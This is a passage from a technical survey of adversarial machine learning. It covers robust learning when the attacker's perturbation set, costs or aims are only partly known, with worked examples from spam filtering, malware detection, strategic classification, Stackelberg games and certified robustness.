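Statisticians have a more general version of this bound. *When Environments Shift* (2026) explains that the Lévy–Prokhorov set around a distribution contains every distribution reachable by moving all inputs a short distance and a fraction ρ of them anywhere. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies this set to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels guaranteed to include the true one with a chosen frequency. The local moves shift the scores the method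 relies on, and the global moves lower the guaranteed frequency by at most ρ. To guarantee 90% when 5% of inputs may move anywhere, the user has to calibrate the method for 95% and also allow for the local moves.

But the attacker chooses $q$. If changes outside the set work better, a spammer will use them on every message, $q$ will be 1 and the bound will be worthless. The repair helps only if something limits $q$. For example, suppose $v$ covers attackers who can change text but not images. A provider could strip the images from most messages and let them through in at most 20% of traffic. Then $q$ can't exceed 0.20.

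The provider also has to measure $q$ over spam alone. If 5% of all mail is spam, then $q$ measured over all mail is at most 0.05, even if every spammer makes changes outside the set. The error rate over all mail then rises by at most five percentage points, but the filter may be missing all of the spam.

### Learning without a description of the set

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) asked whether a learner can become robust to changes without a description of them. Their learner gets ordinary labelled examples and, in the main model, a perfect attack oracle. The oracle takes a classifier and an example, and either returns a permitted change that fools the classifier or confirms that there is none.

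They prove that a class of classifiers is learnable with such an oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the class labels them all correctly. Suppose a filter blocks attachments above a certain size and there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. A learner that always tries the middle of the remaining cutoffs halves their number with each mistake, so the dimension is 10. If the cutoff can be any real number, the halving can continue forever and the dimension is infinite.

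Their simplest algorithm uses the oracle to attack the current classifier on each training example in turn. Whenever an attack succeeds, the algorithm adds it to the data and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. Every successful attack is a mistake by the underlying learner, so at most 10 attacks can succeed in the example with cutoffs. The proof assumes that some classifier in the class withstands every attack. Without that assumption, a similar algorithm comes close to twice the lowest achievable adversarial risk, and a much less efficient one comes close to the lowest.

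Even a learner that knows the distribution of clean data exactly needs queries to find out which changes are possible, and for cutoffs the number of queries must grow in proportion to the Littlestone dimension.

Assuming an oracle also leaves much of the original problem unsolved. Whoever builds the oracle has to encode the perturbation set in it, and finding perfect attacks is generally intractable even for simple sets. Montasser and colleagues therefore also consider imperfect attack programs such as PGD. A learner can guarantee a low error rate against future attacks by the same program, provided the program doesn't adapt.

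Another of their models needs no oracle. A real attacker who knows the current classifier attacks a stream of inputs, and after each success the provider learns the true label and updates the classifier. The number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers. This bound holds for every attacker and perturbation set, but again only if some classifier in the class withstands everything the attacker can do. The bound can also be very large. The dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers in it, so for a network with a million 32-bit weights this calculation allows 32 million successful attacks.

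### A set from a known family

Providers usually know something about the attackers. For instance, they may know that attackers can change each pixel by only a limited amount, but not know the limit. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume that the true set of possible changes belongs to a known family of sets. The easiest case is an ordered family, in which one of any two sets contains the other, as with balls of different radius.

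If the candidate sets of changes are nested, and some classifier in the class makes no errors under any change in the true set, a learner can succeed without seeing any attacks. It finds the largest candidate set for which some classifier in the class makes no errors on the training data under any change in that set, and trains for robustness to it. The true set also meets this condition, so the chosen set contains it, and a classifier robust to the chosen set is also robust to the true one.

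This no longer works if every classifier makes some errors under attack. Suppose half of all inputs are at 0 and belong to class +1, and the other half are at 1 and belong to class −1. Suppose also that the attacker either cannot move inputs or can move them by up to 1.

| Classifier | Errors if the attacker can't move inputs | Errors if the attacker can move them by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separates 0 from 1 | 0% | 100% |
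| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% |

If inputs can move by 1, no classifier has an error below 50%, because the attacker can move every input to the same point. The training data look the same whether or not inputs can move, so no learner can be close to the best in both cases from the data alone. With an attack oracle, the learner can tell the cases apart in one query, by asking the oracle to attack the separating classifier at 0. Lechner and colleagues prove that ordered families are learnable in general with a perfect attack oracle, even if every classifier makes errors.

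A family may also consist of several ordered families, such as balls in different norms (ways of measuring the size of a change). Then the learner needs the oracle even if a fully robust classifier exists. In an example based on the paper's, half of all inputs are at −3 and belong to class 1, and half are at 3 and belong to class 0. The classifier is a cutoff between them. The cutoff has to be close to 3 if the left group can move almost 6 to the right, but close to −3 if the right group can move almost 6 to the left. The learner can't determine from clean data which group can move.

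If both groups may move by unknown amounts that add up to exactly 6, only one cutoff is safe, and no finite number of queries is guaranteed to find it among all real numbers. Restricting the cutoffs to a grid would remove this difficulty.

Lechner and colleagues also allow the classifier to abstain. In the example, the learner can train one classifier for each case and answer only where both agree. It then classifies all unaltered inputs correctly and abstains on everything in between, without any queries. Their loss counts an abstention as an error only on unaltered inputs. That seems reasonable if a person can examine the inputs left unclassified, but an attacker may be able to send more of them than people can handle.

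The next table gives the approximate requirements. $L$ is the Littlestone dimension and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The learner's adversarial risk may exceed the lowest in the class by up to η. I leave out constants, some logarithmic factors and the small probability of failure.

| What the learner knows about the set | Access to attacks | Is a fully robust classifier required? | Examples | Queries |
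|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Perfect oracle | Yes | $L/\eta$ | $L^2/\eta$ |
| It belongs to an ordered family | None | Yes | $d\,2^d/\eta$ | 0 |
| It belongs to an ordered family | Perfect oracle | No | $m=d\,2^d/\eta^2$ | $m^2$ |
| It belongs to one of $k$ ordered families | Perfect oracle | Yes | $d\,2^d/\eta+(\log k)/\eta^2$ | $(\log k)^2/\eta^4$ |
| It belongs to one of $k$ ordered families | None, but may abstain | Yes | $d\,2^dk^2/\eta$ | 0 |

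The VC dimension is often much smaller than the Littlestone dimension, and is 1 for real-valued cutoffs. But $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$ when $d$ is 100, so we can use these bounds to determine what is learnable in principle, but not how many examples a modern network needs.

More recent work extends the theory but keeps its main assumptions. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) compares the learner's loss on the actual perturbation set with the best achievable loss on a slightly larger one, which suits a provider who doesn't know exactly how far inputs can be changed. In *Robust Online Learning*, Ashkezari (2026) studies a learner who faces a sequence of altered inputs and knows only a finite list of possible perturbation sets. The number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds only a few. However, the learner sees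 the original input after each round, which a spammer is unlikely to reveal. Ashkezari leaves open what happens when the learner doesn't see the original input, and when there are infinitely many possible perturbation sets.

### Training on one kind of change and testing on others

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. Suppose an input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the class, and 10,000 very noisy weak features, which average 0.02 in class +1 and −0.02 in class −1. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 can reverse the averages of all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An attacker who can change the features by a total of 2 can reverse the strong one, but can shift the sum of the weak ones, which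 averages 200 or −200 depending on the class, by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore vulnerable to the second attack, and one that relies on the weak features is vulnerable to the first. For data of this kind, no classifier has an average error below 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 against different attacks and tested each on 1,000 images. One attack changed every pixel by up to 4/255, another kept the total change within a limit, and a third rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last two columns, the attacker picks the more damaging of two attacks for each image.

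| Trained against | Pixel limit | Pixel limit or total limit | Pixel limit or rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit | 71.0 | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| Total limit | 53.4 | 53.1 | not tested |
| Rotation | 0.0 | not tested | 0.0 |
| Both attacks in the column | | 61.1 | 65.7 |

A provider who tested the first network only against the attack used in training would have reported 71%. Training against both attacks recovers most of the loss, but the resulting 61.1% is still below the 66.2% that a network would reach if it resisted each attack as well as the specialised networks do. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that random restarts might lower some of these accuracies, though Tramèr and Boneh list 20 restarts per gradient attack on CIFAR-10.

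Even a correct list of attacks isn't enough if attackers can combine them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the permitted rotation and part of the permitted pixel change on the same image. The last network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and a similar network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. The attacker stayed within a fixed overall budget, so combining a full rotation with a full pixel change could do more damage.

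Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks test how far robustness extends to changes that weren't used in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built one for ImageNet that included four new attacks, and found that existing defences gave little protection. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains networks with a limit on how much each pixel can change, and tests them on 23 kinds of change across six datasets. Twelve are AutoAttack's four attacks run in each of three norms, and the rest are common disturbances.

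### Models of malware and working malware

For malware, even specifying the perturbation set is hard. A detector reduces a file to a list of features, and in most models the attacker edits that list directly. In practice, the attacker has to edit the file itself, and the edited file must still carry out its malicious function.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested whether training against the simplified attacker protects against a real one. They modelled the problem as a Stackelberg game with the detector as leader, and solved it approximately by repeatedly attacking the detector, adding the successful attacks to the training data and retraining. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, showed that such retraining, if it converges, minimises an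 upper bound on the loss under attack. The bound applies only to the simplified attacker and the training data, so it doesn't show whether retraining protects against a real attacker.

Their simplified attacker edits features and is penalized for the size of the change. Their real attacker is EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF file and runs each version in an isolated test system to check that it is still malicious. They tried EvadeML on 100 malicious files. The table gives the percentage of these files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

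| Detector | Original | Retrained on feature edits | The same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure of the file) | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost (structure of the file) | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Conserved features are those that the attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware, such as the part of the file that starts a script when someone opens it. Tong and colleagues found 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features. Preventing the simplified attacker from changing these raised the detector's robustness from 62% to 87%.

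Training against a weaker attacker gives better protection here, probably because the original model allowed edits that no real attacker could make, so the detector learned not to rely on features that were in fact safe to use. The model also penalized large edits, although a real attacker can add a lot of harmless content with little effort. The assumed set was therefore too large in some directions and probably too small in others, so the rule about smaller sets doesn't apply.

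The detectors retrained on EvadeML did badly against other attacks, although they have the best results in the table. MalGAN, which adds features typical of harmless files, got past most of them every time, but it never got past the detectors trained on feature edits with the conserved features fixed. (MalGAN produces lists of features, not actual files, though Tong and colleagues consider its changes easy to carry out.) Training on a simplified set that covers many kinds of change can therefore protect a detector better than training on a realistic attack that explores only some.

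Conserved features don't help a detector if the software that extracts them misses them. PDF files may spell out names such as "JavaScript" in hexadecimal code, which the software that extracted PDFRate's features didn't recognise. An attack that encoded names this way always got past a detector that relied only on conserved features, even though the malware still had those features. A detector that used all the features, retrained with the conserved ones fixed, still stopped 98% of the files.

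Android detectors trained against only some of the possible changes were also vulnerable once the attacker had more. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of detector against an attacker who had half of the available changes, then gave the attacker the rest in steps. The attack's average success rate rose from 8.7% with the original half to 91.3% with the full set. When the training covered the full set, the rate was 9.9%.

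### The price of a larger set

Providers could protect themselves by assuming a very large set of possible changes, but this usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the example with inputs at 0 and 1, preparing for a move of 1 means accepting a 50% error rate even if nobody moves anything. A provider who only wants the lowest expected error should prepare for that move only if the chance that attackers can move inputs is above one half.

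In the study by McFadden and colleagues, training against the full set lowered the detectors' average F-measure in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%. The change varied widely between detectors. SecSVM fell from 78.7% to 60.8%, while DeepDrebin gained slightly. The trained detectors also performed slightly better on average over the next three years, with a summary score of 29.5 compared with 26.7. Both scores are poor because malware changes a lot in that time.

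Tong and colleagues found that some of the loss in performance on ordinary files is avoidable. When they made the simplified attacker stronger, SL2013 became slightly more robust but performed noticeably worse on ordinary files. Holding the conserved features fixed improved both robustness and performance on ordinary files. Removing impossible changes from the set is therefore worth some effort, but removing changes that merely seem unlikely gives up the guarantee.

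### Limits that a system can enforce

A provider can sometimes restrict the attacker's options instead of guessing them. It can reject unusual file formats, limit the length of a message or convert every picture to the same size and number of colours. Software can enforce these rules because they apply to the input that arrives. But a limit on changes from the original, such as "at most three words", remains an assumption for a mail provider, which never sees the spammer's first draft and so can't count the changes.

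Rate limits cap how often someone can make changes to the input, but don't alter which changes are possible. The cap helps if it keeps $q$ low or if the attacker needs many attempts.

Format checks work only if the provider's software reads a file the same way as the program that later opens it. Decoding hexadecimal names before extracting features would have stopped the trick against PDFRate. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a similar weak point in Gmail. Its malware classifier depends partly on a single neural network, which an attacker could fool by changing a few bytes of a file. Relatively simple defences made it 75% more robust, even against an attacker who trained more models in the same way.

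Another approach is to design the features so that the easiest changes can't help the attacker. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses monotone detectors, whose score never falls when a feature increases. If attackers can only add material, and additions only raise features, they can't get a blocked file through by adding more. The paper also proves a converse, that any robust detector amounts to a monotone one on suitable hidden features. All the changes in the Android study add code, so a detector that was monotone in the features they add would have withstood the full set of changes as well as the half. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) tests a defence that has provable guarantees, using programs that a tool has rewritten without breaking them. This helps to check whether a guarantee about features applies to real files.

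Monotone detectors can't treat any feature as a sign that a file is harmless, so they can raise more false alarms. In the three-word spam example, the filter that blocks every message with "free" is monotone, so senders can't evade it by adding words, but it blocks more legitimate mail than the filter that treats "meeting" as a good sign. It also fails completely if senders can write "fr3e". The provider can prevent this by converting look-alike characters to ordinary letters first, but a sender can still write "at no cost".

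## When the attacker's aims and costs are only partly known

General-sum Stackelberg models often derive the perturbation set from the attacker's payoffs instead of taking it as given. The set contains the changes that gain the attacker more than they cost, so a provider who misjudges the gain or the cost prepares for the wrong changes.

### A threshold that depends on the attacker's costs

Suppose a classifier gives every malicious input a score of 10 before the attacker edits it. Evasion is worth 1 to the attacker, and lowering the score costs 0.5 per point, so the attacker will lower it by at most 2 points. If the provider flags scores of 8 and above, evasion costs slightly more than 1, so no attacker attempts it and the classifier catches every malicious input.

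If the true cost is 0.4 per point, getting just below 8 costs about 0.8. Every attacker now gains about 0.2 by evading, so the classifier goes from missing no malicious inputs to missing all of them. The jump is this sudden because all the attackers are alike. If their costs varied, a small mistake would let only some through.

The provider can lower the threshold to account for easier edits, but this flags more legitimate inputs. The numbers in the last column are made up but plausible.

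| Scores flagged | Lowest cost per point at which evasion doesn't pay | Legitimate inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and above | 0.50 | 1% |
| 7.5 and above | 0.40 | 1.5% |
| 6 and above | 0.25 | 5% |
| 4 and above | 0.17 | 15% |

A more accurate estimate of the cost can lead to a worse result. If the true cost is 0.5 and the provider estimates 0.52, the threshold is about 8.08 and everyone evades. An estimate of 0.4 is further off, but its threshold of 7.5 catches everything. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen when a leader predicts something that affects the payoffs and the follower already knows it. The paper suggests training the predictor on the payoff its predictions produce. In tests on wildlife and infrastructure protection, this worked better than training for accuracy, although the predictions were less accurate.

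### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study the same problem for people who want a favourable decision. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used this number for admissions, parents could buy books they never read. In the model, the leader publishes a classifier $f$ that answers 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features $x$ then changes them to the $x'$ that maximises

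$$f(x')-c(x,x'),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so people move only if moving costs less than 2. The leader wants the verdict to be right for the original features. The game is not zero-sum, because both sides gain when a good student gets in.

Suppose the school wants to admit children from households with more than 100 books, and each additional book costs 0.02. Parents will buy up to 100 more books, so the school should require 200. Households that already have more than 100 will buy enough to reach 200, and the others won't find it worthwhile.

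Hardt and colleagues prove that if the cost is "separable", meaning it has the form $\max\{0,\,c_2(x')-c_1(x)\}$, a threshold rule on $c_2$ is optimal. The leader only needs to choose the threshold, and an efficient algorithm finds a nearly optimal one from labelled examples. For general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard.

The school has to know the price of books, though. At 0.01 per book, every household with at least one book will buy enough to qualify. At 0.04, parents will buy fewer than 50, and the school will turn away the children it wanted from households with 101 to 150 books.

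Hardt and colleagues tested their method with a wrong cost function on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The algorithm used a linear cost with random errors in its coefficients, while the simulated spammers' true cost also included a squared distance. The method outperformed a linear support vector machine even when spammers changed their posts only a little. But the assumed and true costs had roughly the same overall scale, so the algorithm was set up for about the right amount of manipulation. The test therefore provides little evidence about errors like the one in the threshold example, where every change has a lower cost than expected.

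### Committing once

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, consider a leader, such as a financial regulator, who has to choose one classifier without first observing how people respond. They prove that any error in the assumed relative costs of changing different features can lead to a high error rate on some data. For any two different sets of such costs and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, there is a data distribution for which each set has a perfect classifier, but every classifier that is perfect under the first set has an error rate of $\epsilon$ under the second, and every classifier that is perfect under the second has an error rate of $1-\epsilon$ under the first.

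The proof places the two classes very close together. Suppose 90% of people are unqualified and have a score of 0, while 10% are qualified and have a score of 0.2. If everyone can raise their score by up to 2, a threshold of 2.1 separates the classes perfectly. With the same threshold, if people can actually raise their score by 2.5, everyone gets in and the error rate is 90%. If they can raise it by only 1.5, nobody gets in and the error rate is 10%.

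Most data are less extreme. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also calculate the damage for two equally common classes with normally distributed features. Let $m$ be half the distance between the class means, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $e$ the error in how far the leader expects people to move. The error rate then rises by

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{m}{\sigma}\Big)-\frac12\Big[\Phi\Big(\frac{m-e}{\sigma}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\frac{m+e}{\sigma}\Big)\Big],$$

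where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $m=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the lowest possible error rate is 2.3%. Misjudging the movement by 0.1 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, while misjudging it by 1 raises the error rate to 8% and by 2 to 25%.

A small error in the estimated cost can still cause a large error in the predicted movement when the cost per point is low. If acceptance is worth 1, lowering the cost per point from 0.5 to 0.4 lets people move half a point further, but lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 lets them move 5 points further.

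Assuming a very low cost as a precaution doesn't solve the problem, because qualified people also change their features in response to the classifier. A school that assumes books are cheaper than they are sets a requirement that some qualified applicants can't afford to meet. A low estimate does less harm in spam filtering, because honest senders rarely edit their mail to get past the filter. The filter blocks more legitimate mail but doesn't miss more spam.

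Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's solution is to choose a set $C$ of plausible costs and minimise the largest loss over the whole set:

$$\min_\beta\ \max_{c\in C}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ 1-y\,(\beta\cdot x+r_c(\beta))\big)\big].$$

Here $\beta$ is the list of weights, $y$ is 1 for qualified people and −1 for others, and $r_c(\beta)$ is the most anyone would raise their score under cost $c$. For a fixed classifier, the loss depends on the cost only through $r_c(\beta)$, so the worst cost is easy to find. Adding a penalty proportional to $r_c(\beta)$ makes the problem convex. After $T$ steps, the distance from the optimal value is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

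With high probability over the training data, the result's error rate is bounded for every cost in $C$. The bound doesn't cover costs outside $C$, although Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would decline gradually there. The bound also still relies on a prediction that qualified people will make the effort to qualify, since the formula adds $r_c(\beta)$ to their scores too.

### A prior or a range

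A leader who has some idea of how common different attackers are can use a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The leader lists the possible types of follower, gives each type $\theta$ a prior probability $\mu(\theta)$ and maximises the average payoff:

$$\max_s\ \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,U\big(s,t_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $t_\theta(s)$ is the best response of type $\theta$. Suppose that in the threshold example 90% of attackers pay 0.5 per point and 10% pay 0.25. Flagging scores from 8 misses 10% of malicious inputs. Flagging from 6 misses none but flags 5% of legitimate inputs instead of 1%, so the better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

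With one known attacker type, linear programs find the best mixed commitment quickly. With several types, the problem is NP-hard, as Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala recount in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. Each type may respond differently to the same commitment, so ten types with five possible responses each allow almost ten million combinations of responses. The ARMOR system at Los Angeles airport nevertheless solves such games in practice, using an integer program.

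The Bayesian solution has the lowest expected loss if the prior is right. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the prior is wrong about a share η of the attackers, the true expected loss differs from the value calculated from the prior by at most η. This share includes attackers of types that the prior leaves out.

A leader without a prior may still know a range for each of the follower's payoffs and can prepare for the worst case within those ranges. If the cost per point is between 0.4 and 0.6, the provider flags scores of 7.5 and above. This threshold catches every attacker whose cost is in that range, regardless of how common each cost is, but only if no attacker accepts a cost greater than the value of evasion. Finding the best worst-case strategy is NP-hard in general.

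### Attackers who respond almost optimally

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, allow the follower to choose any response whose payoff is less than δ below the best one. The leader prepares for the most harmful of these:

$$\max_s\ \min_{t\in B_\delta(s)}U(s,t),\qquad B_\delta(s)=\{t:\ V(s,t)>\max_{t'}V(s,t')-\delta\}.$$

In the four-outcome game, if δ is at most 1, the leader plays a with probability $(1-\delta)/2$. This keeps c from being a near-best response and gives the leader $2.5-\delta/2$. If δ is above 1, no commitment rules out c, so the leader always plays a and gets the guaranteed payoff of 1.

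The method works whatever causes the suboptimal response, whether the leader has misjudged the follower's payoffs or the follower hasn't seen the commitment clearly. If the leader's estimate of each payoff is off by less than $e$, a margin of $2e$ is enough. Playing action a 49% of the time yielded only 0.49 when the follower's payoff at (b, d) was 0.9 instead of 1. With δ = 0.2, the leader plays action a 40% of the time and gets 2.4 whether that payoff is 1 or 0.9.

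Gan and colleagues also bound how much value the leader loses through this protection. Let Δ be the largest margin such that, for every follower response, some leader commitment makes that response better for the follower than any other by at least Δ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than Δ, the robust value is at most δ/Δ below the strong Stackelberg value. They prove this by mixing the strong Stackelberg strategy with a commitment that makes the desired response best by Δ, giving that commitment a weight of δ/Δ. They also show that even approximating the best robust commitment closely is NP-hard.

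In the threshold example, a margin of δ = 0.25 again gives a threshold of 7.5. This catches attackers who would accept a net loss of less than 0.25 to evade the classifier, but not one who would accept a cost of 3 to get a particular file through. With several followers, the leader must also consider how they respond to one another. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026), the followers' exact equilibria are very sensitive to the leader's choice.

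### Treating the attack as random

The provider in the 2004 spam game calculates exactly which disguise each message will get. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, object that this requires the two sides to know each other's payoffs and beliefs. Adversarial risk analysis solves the problem for the provider alone. The provider repeatedly draws the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs from probability distributions, finds the best attack for each draw and counts how often each attack comes up. The probability of seeing message $x'$ among spam then becomes

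$$P(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_x \Pr(\text{attacker turns }x\text{ into }x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

In the three-word example, the provider was certain that spammers would add "meeting", so its filter missed 92% of unaltered spam. If the provider instead assumes a 30% chance that spammers change nothing, the odds of spam are 5.8 for a message with "free" but neither of the other words. This is just above the threshold of 5.5, so the filter blocks the message. It then misses 34% of unaltered spam, still misses 20% of altered spam, and blocks 8% of legitimate mail instead of 5%. But if the assumed chance is 28%, the odds are 5.4 and the filter again misses 92% of unaltered spam. The result is still a prediction, and it can depend heavily on the assumed probabilities.

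Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails with a simulated spammer who could add one word. Its accuracy stayed above 87% even when the spammer's estimate of the chance of detection differed from what the filter assumed. A game-theoretic filter that treated this estimate as known did about as well when the spammer behaved as expected and worse when the differences were large. The spammer's gains and costs stayed close to the assumed ones, so the test is evidence of robustness only to mistakes about the spammer's estimate of detection. The provider also has to guess what the spammer believes about the filter, which depends on what the spammer thinks the provider believes, and so on. In practice, the analyst stops at some level of this reasoning and uses a vague prior there.

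Simulating attacks for every incoming message can be slow, so *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) presents a version that accounts for the attacker during training instead.

### Learning from attacks, and attackers who mislead

A provider who can change the classifier repeatedly can learn the attacker's costs from the responses. Suppose the cost per point is somewhere between 0.25 and 1, so that the right threshold is between 6 and 9. The provider tries 7.5 and continues with the lower half of the range if attackers evade, or the upper half if they don't. Ten trials narrow the range to about 0.003 points. But whenever the threshold is too high, every attacker evades detection until the next trial.

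Letchford and colleagues extend this search to games with many actions by locating the boundaries where the follower's best response changes. They rule out misleading responses by assuming that the leader faces a new follower each round, or that the follower cares only about the current round.

More recent methods learn from followers of several types. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025), the leader predicts the follower's type and plays the best commitment against it, which is efficient if the leader can easily learn to predict the types. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) bounds the leader's regret, which is the total shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) deals with a leader who doesn't know the types in advance. A bound on regret doesn't limit the loss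 in any single round, as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out about online methods for strategic classification.

A patient attacker can exploit the learning process. Attackers whose true cost is 0.4 could refrain from evading at every threshold up to 9, as if their cost were 1. Once the provider settles on 9, they can get below it at a cost of about 0.4, for a net gain of about 0.6. If they had responded honestly, the provider would have settled on 7.5 and they would have gained nothing.

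Followers can gain from deception even if they never stop pretending. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a ranger can patrol one of two areas, and there are two equally likely types of poacher. Against type A, the ranger's best strategy is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the ranger 0.5 and the poacher 0. Against type B, it is to patrol each area half the time, which gives both sides 0. If a type A poacher always acts like type B, the ranger patrols each area half the time, which raises the poacher's payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the ranger's from 0.5 to 0.

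The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 slightly more than half the time whenever the poacher seems to be type B. A real type B poacher then attacks area 2, and the ranger loses only about 0.005. To keep pretending to be type B, a type A poacher would also have to attack area 2, and would lose by doing so. The ranger's average payoff is about 0.25, compared with 0 for the best single strategy in the Bayesian game. But finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, and it still requires a complete list of types.

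### Followers who are not fully rational

People may also respond differently from the model because they don't maximise their payoffs. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds three biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make decisions under risk: people weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and overestimate small probabilities.

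These biases can cause errors in both directions. If buying books feels twice as expensive as it is, the parents in the school example will buy fewer than 50 instead of up to 100. The school then wrongly turns away children from households with 101 to 150 books, an error Lv and colleagues call over-defence. Under-defence occurs when people change their features more than a rational person would. With a fixed threshold, changing them more than necessary doesn't affect the verdict, so the harm comes from people who make the effort even though it isn't worthwhile for them.

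Lv and colleagues train the classifier on attacker responses that include these biases. This may make the predicted responses more realistic, but the leader now has to estimate the biases as well as the attacker's costs.

### Unknown payoffs in simultaneous games

In a simultaneous game, the attacker's mistakes about the provider's payoffs matter too. In Sorin's example from Aumann and Maschler, the second player picks left a third of the time, which makes the first player indifferent between top and bottom. Suppose the second player wrongly believes that top-left is worth 4 to the first player instead of 2. The second player then picks left only a fifth of the time, and the first player's equilibrium strategy yields 0.6 instead of 2/3, while the first player's minimax strategy still yields 2/3. A spam filter's equilibrium payoff can likewise fall if the spammer misjudges what the provider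 wants.

The remedies resemble those for Stackelberg games. In a Bayesian game, each player has a prior over the other's type, but *Insider threat modeling* (2019) objects that both players would have to know these priors. Gan and colleagues describe two kinds of robust Nash equilibrium that need no priors. In one, each player may fall short of a best response by up to δ. In the other, each player maximises their own worst-case payoff over a range of possible payoffs. Both assume the opponent plays the corresponding equilibrium strategy, so neither gives the provider a bound against an opponent who plays something else.

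### The price of assuming pure hostility

A provider can avoid estimating the attacker's aims by treating the game as zero-sum. The classifier then has to withstand every change the attacker can make, including changes that cost the attacker more than they gain. In the threshold example, suppose the provider estimates that attackers can lower the score by at most 6 points without ruining the input. If that estimate is right, flagging every score of 4 or higher catches every malicious input, whatever evasion is worth or costs.

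With the lower threshold, however, the classifier flags 15% of legitimate inputs instead of 1%. If half of all inputs are malicious and both kinds of error are equally bad, the lower threshold is better than a threshold of 8 when there is more than a 14% chance that attackers' cost is below 0.5 per point. If only 1% of inputs are malicious and that chance is 50%, the lower threshold is better only if missing a malicious input is at least 28 times as bad as flagging a legitimate one.

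## What can be claimed for a deployed classifier

A provider preparing for a purely hostile attacker only has to show that no permitted change to the inputs can make the existing classifier fail too often, which doesn't require finding an equilibrium. A certificate is a proof, sometimes with a stated confidence, that no change in a given set alters the classifier's output on a particular input. If that output is correct, no attacker limited to those changes can cause an error on that input, whatever the attacker knows or wants.

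Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier's output is both correct and certified. If it is 70%, the adversarial risk on the test set is at most 30%. This bounds the loss of one fixed classifier but does not show whether another would do better.

### A vote under noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get certificates for a network of any size. They take an ordinary classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, that holds a vote. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input $x$, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ a lower bound on the probability that $f$ gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other answer. No change with a Euclidean length below

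$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can then alter the output of $g$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the noise is 0.5 and the top answer has a probability of at least 0.99, the others share at most 0.01 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

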